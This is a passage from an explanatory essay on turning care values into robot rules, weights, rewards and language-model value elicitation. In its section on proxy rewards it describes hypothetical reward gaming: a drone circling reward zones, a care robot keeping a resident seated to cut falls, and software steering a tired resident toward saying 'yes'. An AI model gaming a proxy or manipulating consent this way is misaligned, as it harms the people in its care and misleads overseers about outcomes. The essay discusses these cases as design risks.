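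LEGOS-SLEEC can also check the rules against what people want from the robot. Feng and colleagues define each fault in terms of the behaviours that a rule set allows:

- A rule is redundant if removing it allows no new behaviour.
- A conflict is vacuous if triggering the rule always leads to a violation, and situational if this happens only in certain circumstances, as with the fall and the smoke alarm.
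- A set is over-restrictive if it allows none of the behaviours that contain something desirable.
- A set is insufficient if it still allows something undesirable, which the researchers call a concern.

The paper's example of over-restrictiveness also involves a fall. One rule requires the robot to call support within 10 minutes, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot therefore has to leave by minute 25, so it can't stay with her for at least half an hour, even if people want it to.

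The software can find conflicts and redundancies using only the rules. To check whether the rules are too restrictive or insufficient, it also needs a list of what people hope for and fear, which it can't write itself. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends resolving conflicts first, because the later checks leave out situations in which two rules conflict and can miss problems there.

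Feng and colleagues applied LEGOS-SLEEC to 233 rules for nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress, a system that directs patients through an emergency department, and ALMI. The rule writers had already met to review and agree on each set by hand. The software took less than a minute per system and found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. These counts are approximate because the published totals for the rules vary between papers. Insufficiencies, or gaps in the rules, were much more common than conflicts, and every system had at least one. The writers mostly responded by adding a rule.

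Some reported gaps led to arguments about values. For instance, the writers had to discuss whether it is bad for a system to let patients disconnect the sensors that track their health. Someone had listed this as a concern, but a patient might consider it a right.

The fifth stage checks whether a particular robot will follow the rules, which checking the rules themselves doesn't show. Calinescu and colleagues imagine that ALMI's engineers have let it finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verification tool finds a violation and prints the events that led to it. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and although she agrees to a call, the robot takes five minutes to make it. The fall rule allows four. An engineer can see from this sequence what to change.

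*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines verification as showing that a system meets its specified requirements. A robot that followed the original fall rule perfectly would pass verification, even though it would leave an unconscious person on the floor.

### The care home resident's wishes as rules

The designer of the care home robot might write the following rules, with invented times:

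- **Asking:** when FallDetected then AskResident within 20 seconds
- **Telling the carer:** when FallDetected then AlertCarer within 60 seconds
- **Refusal:** when ResidentRefuses then not AlertCarer within 15 minutes unless painReported then AlertCarer within 10 seconds

Suppose the robot asks in time and the resident says no after 30 seconds, without mentioning pain. The carer's rule requires an alert by second 60, and the refusal rule forbids one. The checking software would report a situational conflict, and the designer would know to bring the resident and the carer together.

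A robot could obey all three rules while alerting the carer after 5 seconds and asking the resident after 15. The resident had wanted to be asked first, but the designer left that requirement out of the rules. To catch the mistake, the designer has to add a concern, "exists AlertCarer and not residentAsked", which describes the carer hearing of a fall before anyone has asked the resident. The software would then report that the rules are insufficient and give a sequence like the one above as proof.

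Whether to add that concern depends on whether the resident meant "anyone" to include the carer. If not, the designer can remove the conflict by replacing the ban on alerting her with a ban on calls outside the home. The software can't suggest this change because it has no information about what the resident meant.

Writing the rules out also shows that "Respect her refusal unless she is in pain" doesn't specify when to check for pain. Suppose she refuses after 30 seconds and says at minute 3 that her hip hurts. The robot evaluated painReported when she refused, so the exception doesn't apply. The designer can add a rule for pain she reports later, but this would conflict with the ban, which still has twelve and a half minutes to run. A long ban is probably the wrong way to represent a refusal she might withdraw at any moment.

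### SLEEC@run.time

De Sanctis and colleagues built a system, SLEEC@run.time, that applies the rules while a robot works. Their robot is meant for a rehabilitation centre, where it guides patients with diabetes through exercises and a strict diet. It receives heart rate, activity and glucose trends from a smartwatch and counts repetitions with a camera. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the situation, works out what the rules require and makes the robot do that ahead of its planned actions. Because the rules are separate from the rest of the software, the team can change them without reprogramming the robot.

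The researchers drafted a set of rules and revised it after interviewing four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, ending up with nine rules. The academics found the rules generally correct and improved several of them. One rule covers a patient who cares about privacy and exercises behind a closed door. In the final version, the robot asks permission to keep the door open if the room is too warm. One academic also prompted a new rule, under which the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired, unless he prefers to exercise in silence.

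The experts disagreed about the rule that stops the robot from sharing medical data without the patient's consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers labelled it a legal requirement. The label doesn't change what the robot does, but someone who later searches for rules that protect autonomy won't find this one.

In the main test, the researchers generated 750 situations by assigning random values to the conditions in the rules. The enforcer chose the expected obligation every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, including Wi-Fi communication with a small wheeled robot, which is fast enough for anything in the nine rules. The researchers also generated artificial sets of up to 60 rules with 20 clauses each. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but stayed short for sets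 as large as those people have written.

The perfect score shows only that the software applies the rules faithfully, because the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules, under the same reading of "unless". The software would pass even if it only reminded the awake patient at risk of hypoglycaemia to eat. De Sanctis and colleagues say, about an exercise rule, that the robot's ordinary programming should deal with severe physical problems. That may be sensible, but it means the rule set alone doesn't show how the robot treats a patient in danger.

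The test also supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to judge whether anyone was distressed, tired or in pain. The researchers tried one rule, for when a patient stops exercising, on a real humanoid robot called ARI. ARI displayed an exercise and asked the user how to go on. The rule tells the robot to wait a minute before it shows the next exercise, but the prototype didn't yet implement time limits. The researchers report no trials with patients.

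### Who wrote the rules

Potential users of ALMI and their carers, at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, helped define its two use cases, so they had some say in what the robot is for. Calinescu and colleagues say the idea of checking for assent came from the researchers' awareness of international frameworks on AI ethics, and don't attribute it to anyone in Barcelona.

ALMI's full set has 39 rules. Feng and colleagues report that two technical and two non-technical stakeholders wrote them, and that everyone who wrote rules for the nine systems was also an author of the paper. These writers were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, give a slightly different list that includes a doctor. Neither list includes anyone who took part as a patient, resident or care worker. The authors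 and four academics produced the rehabilitation rules.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem of using co-authors as stakeholders. They kept the people who developed the software apart from those who wrote the rules, and argue that in practice, too, people will use the software to correct rules they wrote themselves. This is a fair answer if the aim is to find out whether the software helps, but it doesn't make the rules evidence of what people in care want. Townsend's method doesn't exclude people in care, and Calinescu and colleagues name users among those who should help write rules.

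The language may put some of them off. Participants in an early study by Kolyakov and colleagues found writing rules difficult and slow, partly because the software didn't point out typing errors and they had to guess what was wrong. The team has since added an editor that catches such errors, and explanations of faults that leave out irrelevant details. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions, and all four resolved problems faster with the new one. But they were professionals working on prepared cases, so their results are little evidence of how an 85-year-old resident would manage.

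Residents may not need to read rules or learn their notation. When LEGOS-SLEEC finds a gap or a conflict, it produces a sequence of events that is almost a vignette, such as "you fall, you say no, and a minute later the smoke alarm goes off." A researcher could read this to a resident and ask what the robot should do. People in care would then have a say in the cases the rules leave undecided.

### Readable rules and unstated numbers

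Rules are easier to inspect than most other parts of a robot. A resident's daughter who reads the fall rule can ask why the ban lasts four minutes, or point out that her mother is deaf, and the engineers can find the clause she means. This makes disagreements specific enough to discuss, as happened with the one about disconnecting sensors. The checking software can also prove that a set of rules has no conflicts, which nobody could do reliably by reading dozens of rules with exceptions and deadlines.

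The proof covers the words in the rules, however, and much depends on how engineers define them. In the rehabilitation rules, the robot asks about the door if the room is "too warm", which the code defines as 26 degrees or more. A frail patient might be cold at that temperature. Somebody would also have to decide when a person is "highly distressed", because the curtain rule doesn't define it. Even the visible numbers can be hard to justify. ALMI's alarm rule gives the robot two minutes to call, while an otherwise similar rule in Kolyakov and colleagues' paper gives it five minutes. Neither paper explains its figure. It would help to print each threshold next to its rule, with the name of the person who chose it and the reason.

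Nobody can list every situation in advance, either. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) argues that what is obviously reasonable to people in a situation is very difficult to write as requirements. A carer who finds a resident stretching on the floor won't call for help, but ALMI's fall rule applies to anyone the robot finds on the floor.

Calinescu and colleagues accept this. They quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable set of circumstances, and they list when a rule set is sufficient as an open problem. They want formal criteria for when to stop adding rules, and methods that help stakeholders negotiate priorities. De Sanctis and colleagues emphasise that their rules are easy to change, and hope to let users negotiate an obligation with the robot. Being able to add a rule quickly helps only after someone has noticed the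 gap, perhaps because the robot has already let a person down.

Robots that adapt their own rules to each user might notice sooner. Calinescu and colleagues consider such adaptation necessary in people's homes, but they say researchers still have to find a way to do it without losing the formal guarantees. They also note that people may need to renew a consent only after days or weeks, while a robot updates its picture of the world several times a second. The three ALMI rules use only what the resident says while she is on the floor, but the fall robot would also have to take into account a wish she expressed weeks ago.

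Calinescu and colleagues' firmest reply is that a team should sometimes cancel the project. They consider cancellation a positive outcome if stakeholders can't agree on the rules, or if the robot would need a capability that nobody can build or afford. A home whose robot can't distinguish a dazed "no" from a considered one would have to do without the robot, or give it a job in which the difference doesn't matter.

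## Values written as weights and reward functions

With SLEEC rules, the designer has to settle each conflict that the checking software finds. Instead of writing rules, she could score every action open to the robot on each value, multiply each score by a weight that reflects the value's importance, and add up the results. The robot takes the action with the highest total. It can therefore choose an action even in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, as long as someone can supply the scores.

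### Scores, weights and a total

The total for an action a is

U(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

where sᵢ(a) is the action's score on value i and wᵢ is the weight of that value. The weights normally add up to 1.

Suppose the woman on the floor has just said no, and the robot can either call the carer at once or wait and ask again. The designer gives safety the weight w and autonomy the weight 1 − w. Her scores, which are invented like the rest of the case, run from 0 to 1:

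| Action | Safety | Autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call at once | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) |
| Wait and ask again | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5w + 0.9(1 − w) |

Compared with waiting, calling gains 0.4 on safety and loses 0.7 on autonomy. If w is the weight on safety and 1 − w is the weight on autonomy, the two options score the same when 0.4w = 0.7(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.64. The robot calls only when w is above that. If the designer thinks safety matters slightly more than autonomy and sets w at 0.55, the robot waits, because waiting scores 0.68 and calling scores 0.585.

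Now a colleague objects to the autonomy scores. She thinks the top of the scale should be kept for larger matters, such as choosing where to live, so she halves both scores, to 0.1 and 0.45. This makes the totals equal at w ≈ 0.47. With w still at 0.55, calling scores 0.54 and the alternative about 0.48, so the robot calls. The robot's behavior has changed even though nobody has changed their mind about safety or autonomy.

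A weight is an exchange rate between two scales. At w = 0.55, one point of safety is worth about 1.2 points of autonomy, but this has no meaning until somebody defines a point of each. Interviews don't supply those definitions. The Swiss caregiver put safety first for residents who can't judge the danger, but gave no amounts. The hundred-dollar method produces amounts but doesn't define the points either, since nobody asks how much privacy the dollars buy.

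Decision analysts avoid the problem by asking people to compare specific improvements, a technique called swing weighting. An interviewer could ask the resident, "Would you rather have a carer with you in two minutes instead of twenty, or have nobody come in until you agree?" She can answer without putting a number on either. Her answer applies only to those two improvements, so the designer has to score the actions using the same end points.

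### Inferring weights from choices

Another approach is to show people pairs of actions, record which they choose, and work out the weights that best explain the choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their totals:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

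If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. A difference of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The researcher replaces U with the weighted sum and uses software to search for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. The weights don't need to add up to 1 at this stage, because their overall size reflects how consistently people choose.

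Suppose a group of residents considers the fall case and splits evenly between calling and waiting. The two totals must then be equal, so the safety weight is 7/4 of the autonomy weight, or 0.64 when the two weights are rescaled to sum to 1. With the colleague's halved scores, the same answers would give 0.47, and the robot would behave as before. Weights inferred this way work with the scores used to infer them, but go wrong if someone copies them into a project with different scores. If three quarters of the residents had chosen calling, this one question would not have been enough to determine the weights, because many pairs would explain the result equally well.

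The model's output does not show whether its assumptions are false. Residents who are all undecided produce the same even split as a group in which half would always call and half would always wait. The model also assumes that a person's answers are reasonably steady, which research on kidney allocation gives some reason to doubt, and that people weigh values at all. It will still produce a set of weights for someone who follows a strict rule.

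Choices between pairs can also help with the scores. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a value by ranking whole courses of behaviour by how well they respect it, then represents the ranking with a numerical function. For the fall robot, residents would read two accounts of an evening and pick the one that respected the woman's autonomy more, which is easier than defending a score of 0.2. But a ranking shows only which evening was better, not by how much. The original and halved autonomy scores rank calling and waiting in the same order, so these choices alone can't show which set of scores is right.

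### Ten values ranked by Korean experts

In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare the values themselves, judging how many times more important one is than another, usually on a scale up to 9. Suppose a participant rates safety twice as important as autonomy and four times as important as privacy, and autonomy twice as important as privacy. Safety's ratios to itself, autonomy and privacy are 1, 2 and 4, and their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 2. The same calculation gives 1 for autonomy and 0.5 for privacy. Dividing each by their sum, 3.5, gives weights of 0.57 for safety, 0.29 for autonomy and 0.14 for privacy. Her answers are perfectly consistent because multiplying the safety-to-autonomy ratio by the autonomy-to-privacy ratio gives the safety-to-privacy ratio she stated. Real answers rarely are, so researchers calculate a consistency ratio, which is zero for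 perfect consistency and rises as the answers contradict one another.

Kim, Park and Ryu (2022), in *Social Values of Care Robots*, used the process to weight ten values. They first interviewed nine older or disabled people who receive care and 15 caregivers, who watched a ten-minute video beforehand because they were unfamiliar with care robots. The researchers arranged the responses in a tree with three main branches: social, innovative and economic values. Thirteen experts, including care-robot specialists, experienced care-facility staff and government officials, then made the comparisons by email. The researchers accepted consistency ratios below 0.2, twice the usual textbook limit, and encouraged some experts whose answers might not be consistent enough to revise them.

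The last column below, which is not from the study, shows the weights the tree would produce if every expert had rated the items at each branching point as equally important.

| Value | Weight in the study | Weight with no preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour- and health-related benefits | 0.196 | 0.167 |
| Technology innovation | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Providing essential care | 0.093 | 0.056 |
| Competent caregiving | 0.083 | 0.056 |
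| Independent living | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Security in the workplace | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Function, health and safety | 0.079 | 0.056 |
| Organisational innovation | 0.068 | 0.167 |
| Development and management costs | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Autonomy and needs | 0.065 | 0.056 |

Autonomy came last, with about a third of the weight of technology innovation, and Zhong and Schmiedel mention its low rank in their review. But experts with no preferences would have produced almost the same ratio, because technology innovation shares its main branch with one other value, while autonomy shares its branch with five. When the experts compared autonomy directly with the other two health values, it received 0.302, not far below an equal third. The low weights for costs and organisational innovation need explaining more than autonomy's rank does, because they are far below what experts with no preferences would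 have given.

The study therefore doesn't show that Korean experts care little about autonomy. The weights were also produced for a different decision, whether to promote or stop the development of care robots. The experts favoured promotion by 0.828 to 0.172. A designer who put the ten weights into a robot would be using answers about industrial policy to decide how it behaves in someone's bedroom. The comparisons also have the gap described earlier, because the question "how many times more important is safety than autonomy?" leaves out how much of either is at stake.

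### Rewards for a machine that learns

A robot that has to make a series of decisions can learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each one. It gradually learns a policy, a way of choosing an action in every situation, that collects as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The software therefore maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

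The designer's values enter the system through its rewards, which programmers mostly set by hand. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a medical drone should lose 10 points for a minute's delay and not 50. They cite papers on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranges from 10 to 1,000 points, and experiments in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a workable reward for a grid of sixteen squares. They propose calculating rewards from mathematical models that specialists already trust. For a drone flying over a game reserve, for example, they use equations for predator and prey populations. In their simulations, the calculated rewards worked better than the ones they had set by hand.

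A medical model could perhaps estimate the harm of lying on a floor for an hour, but it's hard to see what model would estimate the harm of being found there by someone she didn't want to see. Using a model doesn't remove the value judgements either. To direct emergency aid, Rigley and colleagues multiply the predicted deaths, the number of people affected and the cost of the damage. They assume that all three are equally important, which an aid agency might well dispute.

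Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives each action a separate reward for each value. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir demonstrate this with a simulated firefighter in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The simulation starts with a moderate fire, four people inside, poor visibility and equipment that isn't ready. The values are professionalism, which means keeping to the organisation's rules, and proximity, which means understanding the community and how the fire affects it. The researchers scored every action on both values, from −1 to 1. Stopping to assess the situation gets 1 for professionalism but −0.5 for proximity, because it delays the rescue. A protocol of assessing, putting out the fire and only then bringing people out gets overall scores of 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity.

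The low score for proximity has a lot to do with the discount factor, which the researchers set at 0.7. Each rescue earns the full point for proximity, but the rescues come fifth to eighth in the sequence, when a point counts for only 0.24 to 0.08. If a fall robot used the same factor and made one decision a minute, an injury ten minutes away would count for less than 3 per cent of an immediate one. Whoever chose that factor would be deciding, possibly without realising it, how much a long wait on the floor matters.

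The software then looks for the Pareto-optimal protocols. A protocol is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. It found 50, and a person has to pick one. The researchers imagine a decision-maker who picks the protocol with the highest score for proximity, 0.74, and a score of 0.48 for professionalism. That protocol starts with evacuation, and under the rules of the simulation, evacuating in poor visibility without the equipment injures the firefighter. The two scores don't show the injury, because the firefighter's health is not one of the values, and the simulation applies a separate penalty only if the firefighter is incapacitated. A care manager choosing from a similar chart would also miss any harm that the designer hadn't made into a value.

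The closest example from care handles one decision at a time and doesn't use reinforcement learning. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for recommending treatment, developed with hospital clinicians in Barcelona. It starts from examples of actions for particular patients, each scored on four values from medical ethics: beneficence (helping the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), justice and autonomy. Software learns to predict the scores of new actions, discards those that aren't Pareto-optimal, and lets the user choose among the rest. The researchers deliberately give no value priority, in keeping with the theory from which the four values come. They had not yet analysed how the method would affect a real hospital's protocols.

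In the fall case, suppose the robot could also record the fall and do nothing, which scores 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for autonomy. The method would discard this option, because waiting and asking again is safer and equally good for autonomy. It would keep both calling and waiting, whichever set of autonomy scores the designer used, because halving the scores doesn't change which action scores higher for autonomy. This avoids the problem of scales only by leaving the difficult choice to a person. In the Barcelona proposal, that person is the user of the software, and the chosen action then becomes obligatory for every patient in the same state. A patient might reasonably ask why a clinician's choice should settle how much her autonomy counts.

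### Autonomy first, except for serious harm

The philosophers Heather Draper and Tom Sorell had ranked autonomy above five other values for robot companions. They tested the ranking in 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who cared for them, and paid carers. They discussed four scenarios about people living at home with a robot. In one, the robot urges Maria to move about and take her medicine. In another, Frank's daughter wants the robot to interest him in an online fishing forum, but he resists.

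Participants mostly looked for a compromise, and some assumed that the person and the provider had agreed beforehand what the robot might do. Where no compromise was possible, they generally thought the older person's wishes should prevail. Paid carers were the least willing to give way. Most participants accepted persuasion from a human, but they worried that a machine that never tires could wear someone down.

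They reacted differently to Louis, who falls often and has chosen not to let his robot call for help. He has spent a long time on the floor as a result, which makes more work for his daughters-in-law. Every group mostly felt that the robot should summon help whatever Louis had said. But participants wanted him to have time to get up first, and to have some say over how long the robot waits and whom it contacts. One Dutch carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. The groups didn't agree on how long the robot should wait, and spoke vaguely of when he would come to harm.

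Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between the values in their framework, and they acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. They don't claim the views are typical. Still, "autonomy first, except for serious harm" is a plausible priority that a designer might want to build into a system.

No single pair of weights can put autonomy first in ordinary cases and safety first when serious injury is at stake. Suppose a resident refuses to wear padded hip protectors, and nagging her would raise safety by 0.3 and lower autonomy by 0.1. If w is the weight on safety and 1 − w the weight on autonomy, the system will respect her refusal only if 0.3w is less than 0.1(1 − w), so w must be below 0.25. Now suppose a man can't get up, and sending an alert would raise safety by 0.6 and lower autonomy by 0.7. The system will send the alert only if w is above 0.54.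 The designer could keep the weighted sum by stretching the safety scale so that serious injury scores far below everything else. But the priority would then be in the scores, and someone who checked only the weights would miss it.

A second difficulty is that a robot using a weighted sum may never choose the compromise that participants favoured. Suppose that this compromise, giving the woman on the floor ten minutes and then alerting the carer, scores 0.7 for safety and 0.5 for autonomy. It is Pareto-optimal, since each alternative is worse on one of the values. Yet calling at once has a higher total whenever w is above 0.6, and waiting and asking again has a higher total whenever w is below about 0.67. At every possible weight, at least one alternative beats the compromise, so the robot will never choose it.

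A lexical ordering ranks actions by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. Exact ties are rare when scores have decimals, so the second value hardly ever affects the choice. The robot would leave Louis on the floor if autonomy came first, and would give reminders about hip protectors all day if safety did.

A threshold works better here. If the robot must choose an action with a safety score of at least 0.6 and then maximise autonomy, it selects the ten-minute compromise. This is close to what the focus groups described, but the result depends heavily on one number. The robot cannot choose an action that scores 0.59, however much the resident wants it, and extra safety above 0.6 has no effect on its choice. The limit can also apply to a whole course of action, as *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) discusses.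 That makes sense for reminders, because three in a day may be fine but thirty would be harassment.

Some researchers prefer a softer trade-off between alignment and performance to a threshold. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* reports a test on a toy problem called BreakableBottles, in which the software learned faster with a cautious but flexible trade-off than with a threshold. Faster learning doesn't show which method better matches what people in care want.

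The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson tried to learn from cases which duties should take priority. Rigley and colleagues quote their view that ethical issues should not be "left for programmers to decide". When a patient refuses medicine, the Andersons' eldercare robot, which gives reminders to take it, must either accept the refusal or notify someone. The Andersons started with cases in which ethicists agreed on the right action, and described each action by how far it satisfied or violated duties such as preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. A learning program then searched for a principle that gave the agreed answer in every case. The principle compares two actions by how much they differ on each duty. For example, it might make notifying someone right if that prevents enough harm compared with accepting the refusal, however much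 it reduces autonomy.

Such a principle can express an exception for serious harm, and people can read it and argue with it, as they can with SLEEC rules. It still needs a score for every duty, although a few whole numbers are enough. The bigger limitation is that it can be learned only from cases people already agree on. There may be no agreed case that covers a woman who refuses help with a painful hip and had asked in advance that nobody come without her permission.

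### Whether autonomy and safety share a scale

All these methods, except a strict lexical ordering and the Pareto method, require someone to judge how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. Some philosophers, among them Joseph Raz, have argued that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them both. A well-known argument for this, applied to the fall case, runs as follows:

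1. A total can rank two actions correctly only if one is better than the other or they are exactly equally good.
2. If two actions are exactly equally good, even a small improvement to one makes it better than the other.
3. For some residents, neither calling at once nor waiting is better.
4. If the robot also brings a blanket while it waits, this is an improvement, but for these residents waiting still isn't better than calling.
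5. By premises 2 and 4, calling and waiting were not exactly equally good, and by premise 3 neither was better.
6. Therefore no total ranks them correctly.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The third and fourth premises are the easiest to doubt, because a resident may not know which action is better. Someone looking at two distant people of about the same height can't tell who is taller, even if one of them puts on thicker socks, but one of them is still taller. Defenders of the argument answer that the resident may know every relevant fact about both actions and still find neither better. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par".

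Engineers reply, more practically, that the robot will either call or wait, and that either choice gives up some of one value for the other. They conclude that a designer who refuses to set weights still sets them implicitly, and would do better to set them openly.

The first part of this reply is right, because a robot that waits when nobody can agree on the weights still leaves a woman on the floor. The second part doesn't follow. People choose between a job near their family and a more interesting one far away without measuring family and interest in the same units, and their choice doesn't prove that they had a hidden exchange rate. The ten-minute compromise is also a definite design that no pair of weights would have produced. So the designer has to decide and should record the decision, but she doesn't have to pretend that she reached it by measuring the values on a common scale.

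She could describe the three courses of action to the resident on a quiet afternoon and ask which one the resident would want. The resident can choose without weighting any values. Software can also keep the values separate when it advises a person. VALAWAI, the European research project that helped to fund the Barcelona work, plans a tool that would show a clinician how far a proposed action upholds or breaks each value. It would cover privacy and cost-effectiveness as well as the four values from medical ethics. Such a tool suits a hospital better than a bedroom at night, where no clinician is present to read the display.

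### A good score and a worse life

A score always measures a proxy for a value, and software that gets very good at raising the score can damage the value itself. Rigley and colleagues had to prevent a simple case of this. Their aid drone was supposed to fly to its destination through the areas in greatest need, but positive rewards for passing through those areas could have led it to circle there and never arrive. They shifted the rewards below zero so that every extra step reduced the drone's total reward.

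The same thing can happen in care with a reward that looks sensible. Suppose a home wants to keep its residents safe and uses the number of falls as the proxy. Its robot can walk a resident to the dining room or bring meals to her chair, and it loses 10 points each time she falls. If she falls on one walk in 200, the robot loses an average of 0.05 points per walk and none when it brings a meal. The software will learn to bring every meal, so her falls will drop and the home may report a success.

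But she valued safety partly because she wanted to keep walking. After some months in the chair her legs are weaker, and she might fall on one walk in 100. The expected penalty for a walk has doubled, so the reward function now favours the chair even more strongly. An extra 0.08 points per walk would have been enough to keep her walking at the start, but it wouldn't get her walking again now.

Zhong and Schmiedel point out that residents may enjoy having a robot turn on the light for them, but if they rely on it for simple tasks, they lose mental stimulation and gradually some of their autonomy. A robot rewarded for fulfilling requests would score higher the more residents relied on it, even as they lost autonomy. Spoken assent, which the ALMI rules use as a proxy for autonomy, would be a risky reward for the same reason. Software that gained a point whenever a resident agreed to a call could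 learn to ask when she is tired, or to word the question so that "yes" is the easy answer.

Keeping the rewards separate makes such problems easier to notice. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) cites research suggesting that dividing a reward into its parts helps explain a system's decisions. If the home had given walking its own reward, staff could have seen that reward fall while the safety score rose. The home should also keep some measures out of the reward, because training does not push the software to distort a figure that never affects its score. These could include how far the resident walks in a week and what she says about her days.

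## Language models that extract values and follow written principles

To use rules or weights, someone has to turn what a resident says into clauses or numbers. A language model can work directly from the resident's words, and designers can use one in two ways. It can interview people, or read interview transcripts, and produce a list of values. It can also run the care system itself, following the home's values as written instructions.

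### A chatbot that asks what people attend to

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduced moral graph elicitation, in which a chatbot conducts the interviews. The paper defines values more narrowly than Friedman does, as criteria that people use to make a choice and that matter to them beyond that choice. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value in this sense.

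The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked each participant how a system like ChatGPT should answer a difficult message. One message came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework. The chatbot then asked what the participant would pay attention to when making such a choice. If the reply was a slogan, it could ask what good thing the slogan protects, when the participant had lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so. It used the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit their cards, and 97 per cent of them ended up with one.

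These cards are far more specific than the single words in the Swiss and Dutch decks. An invented card for the woman who fell might have the title "Asked first" and these lines:

- whether I can still get up by myself
- who will see me on the floor
- whether the person who comes waits for my answer

A designer can do more with this than with "autonomy". The second line, for instance, suggests letting her choose which carer comes.

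To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person stops choosing by one value and starts choosing by another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value's card to the new one's for that context. They ranked the cards with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a card a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring cards. If people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, the votes for B also raise C's score.

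The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation, and produced 85 cards and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own card had ended up in a fair position. Among participants who told the chatbot that they had had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy", which came from about 13 of their 60 conversations. It rose in the ranking as more votes came in. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone choosing experts, though the evidence is a single card from a small number of conversations.

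The stories are the weakest part of the method. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have approved a change because its story was well told. They acknowledge this problem and say it needs more work. A test would be to show half the participants a story with the change reversed. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would be poor evidence of which values participants consider wiser.

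Participants selected cards written for other people's scenarios about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time). The researchers conclude that the values generalise to new situations, but the cards may instead be so agreeable that people endorse them in any situation. That would be a problem for a graph whose arrows are supposed to depend on context.

A care home would have to decide when to follow a majority vote. If most residents and staff judged that letting a carer take a quick look is wiser than insisting on being asked first, that could be a sensible default for a new resident who hasn't said anything yet. It wouldn't be a reason to overrule a resident who has said she wants to be asked.

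The 2024 trial produced the graph but left training a model for later. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) has since placed the method in a wider programme on "thick models of value", alongside systems that learn norms from collective behaviour.

### Transcripts coded by a model

A model can also do some of the thematic coding that researchers do by hand, and it does this best when given a list of codes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that several models applied predefined codes to transcripts from humanitarian work as well as average human coders did. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a model labelled survey answers with values from a list based on Schwartz's theory. Its agreement with a human coder, corrected for chance, was 0.55, compared with 0.49 between two humans.

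Matching human experts is a modest achievement for a model when the experts agree little with each other. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) had six experts name the main Schwartz values in 12 interviews, and their agreement was only 0.389. The study treated the majority vote as the right answer, so a model could score well by reproducing a reading that some of the experts rejected.

Models have more trouble saying what a passage means. In the health service interviews from *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), the model picked the same quotations as the human researcher but often overgeneralised them. A model might reduce the resident's story about being wheeled past the dining room in her nightdress to "values privacy", leaving out the detail a designer needs. Small models can also mix useful codes with many irrelevant ones. In *Can LLMs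 Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), two small models coded 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence. At best they captured all 11 of the human coders' final codes, but on average only 10 per cent of their output was relevant.

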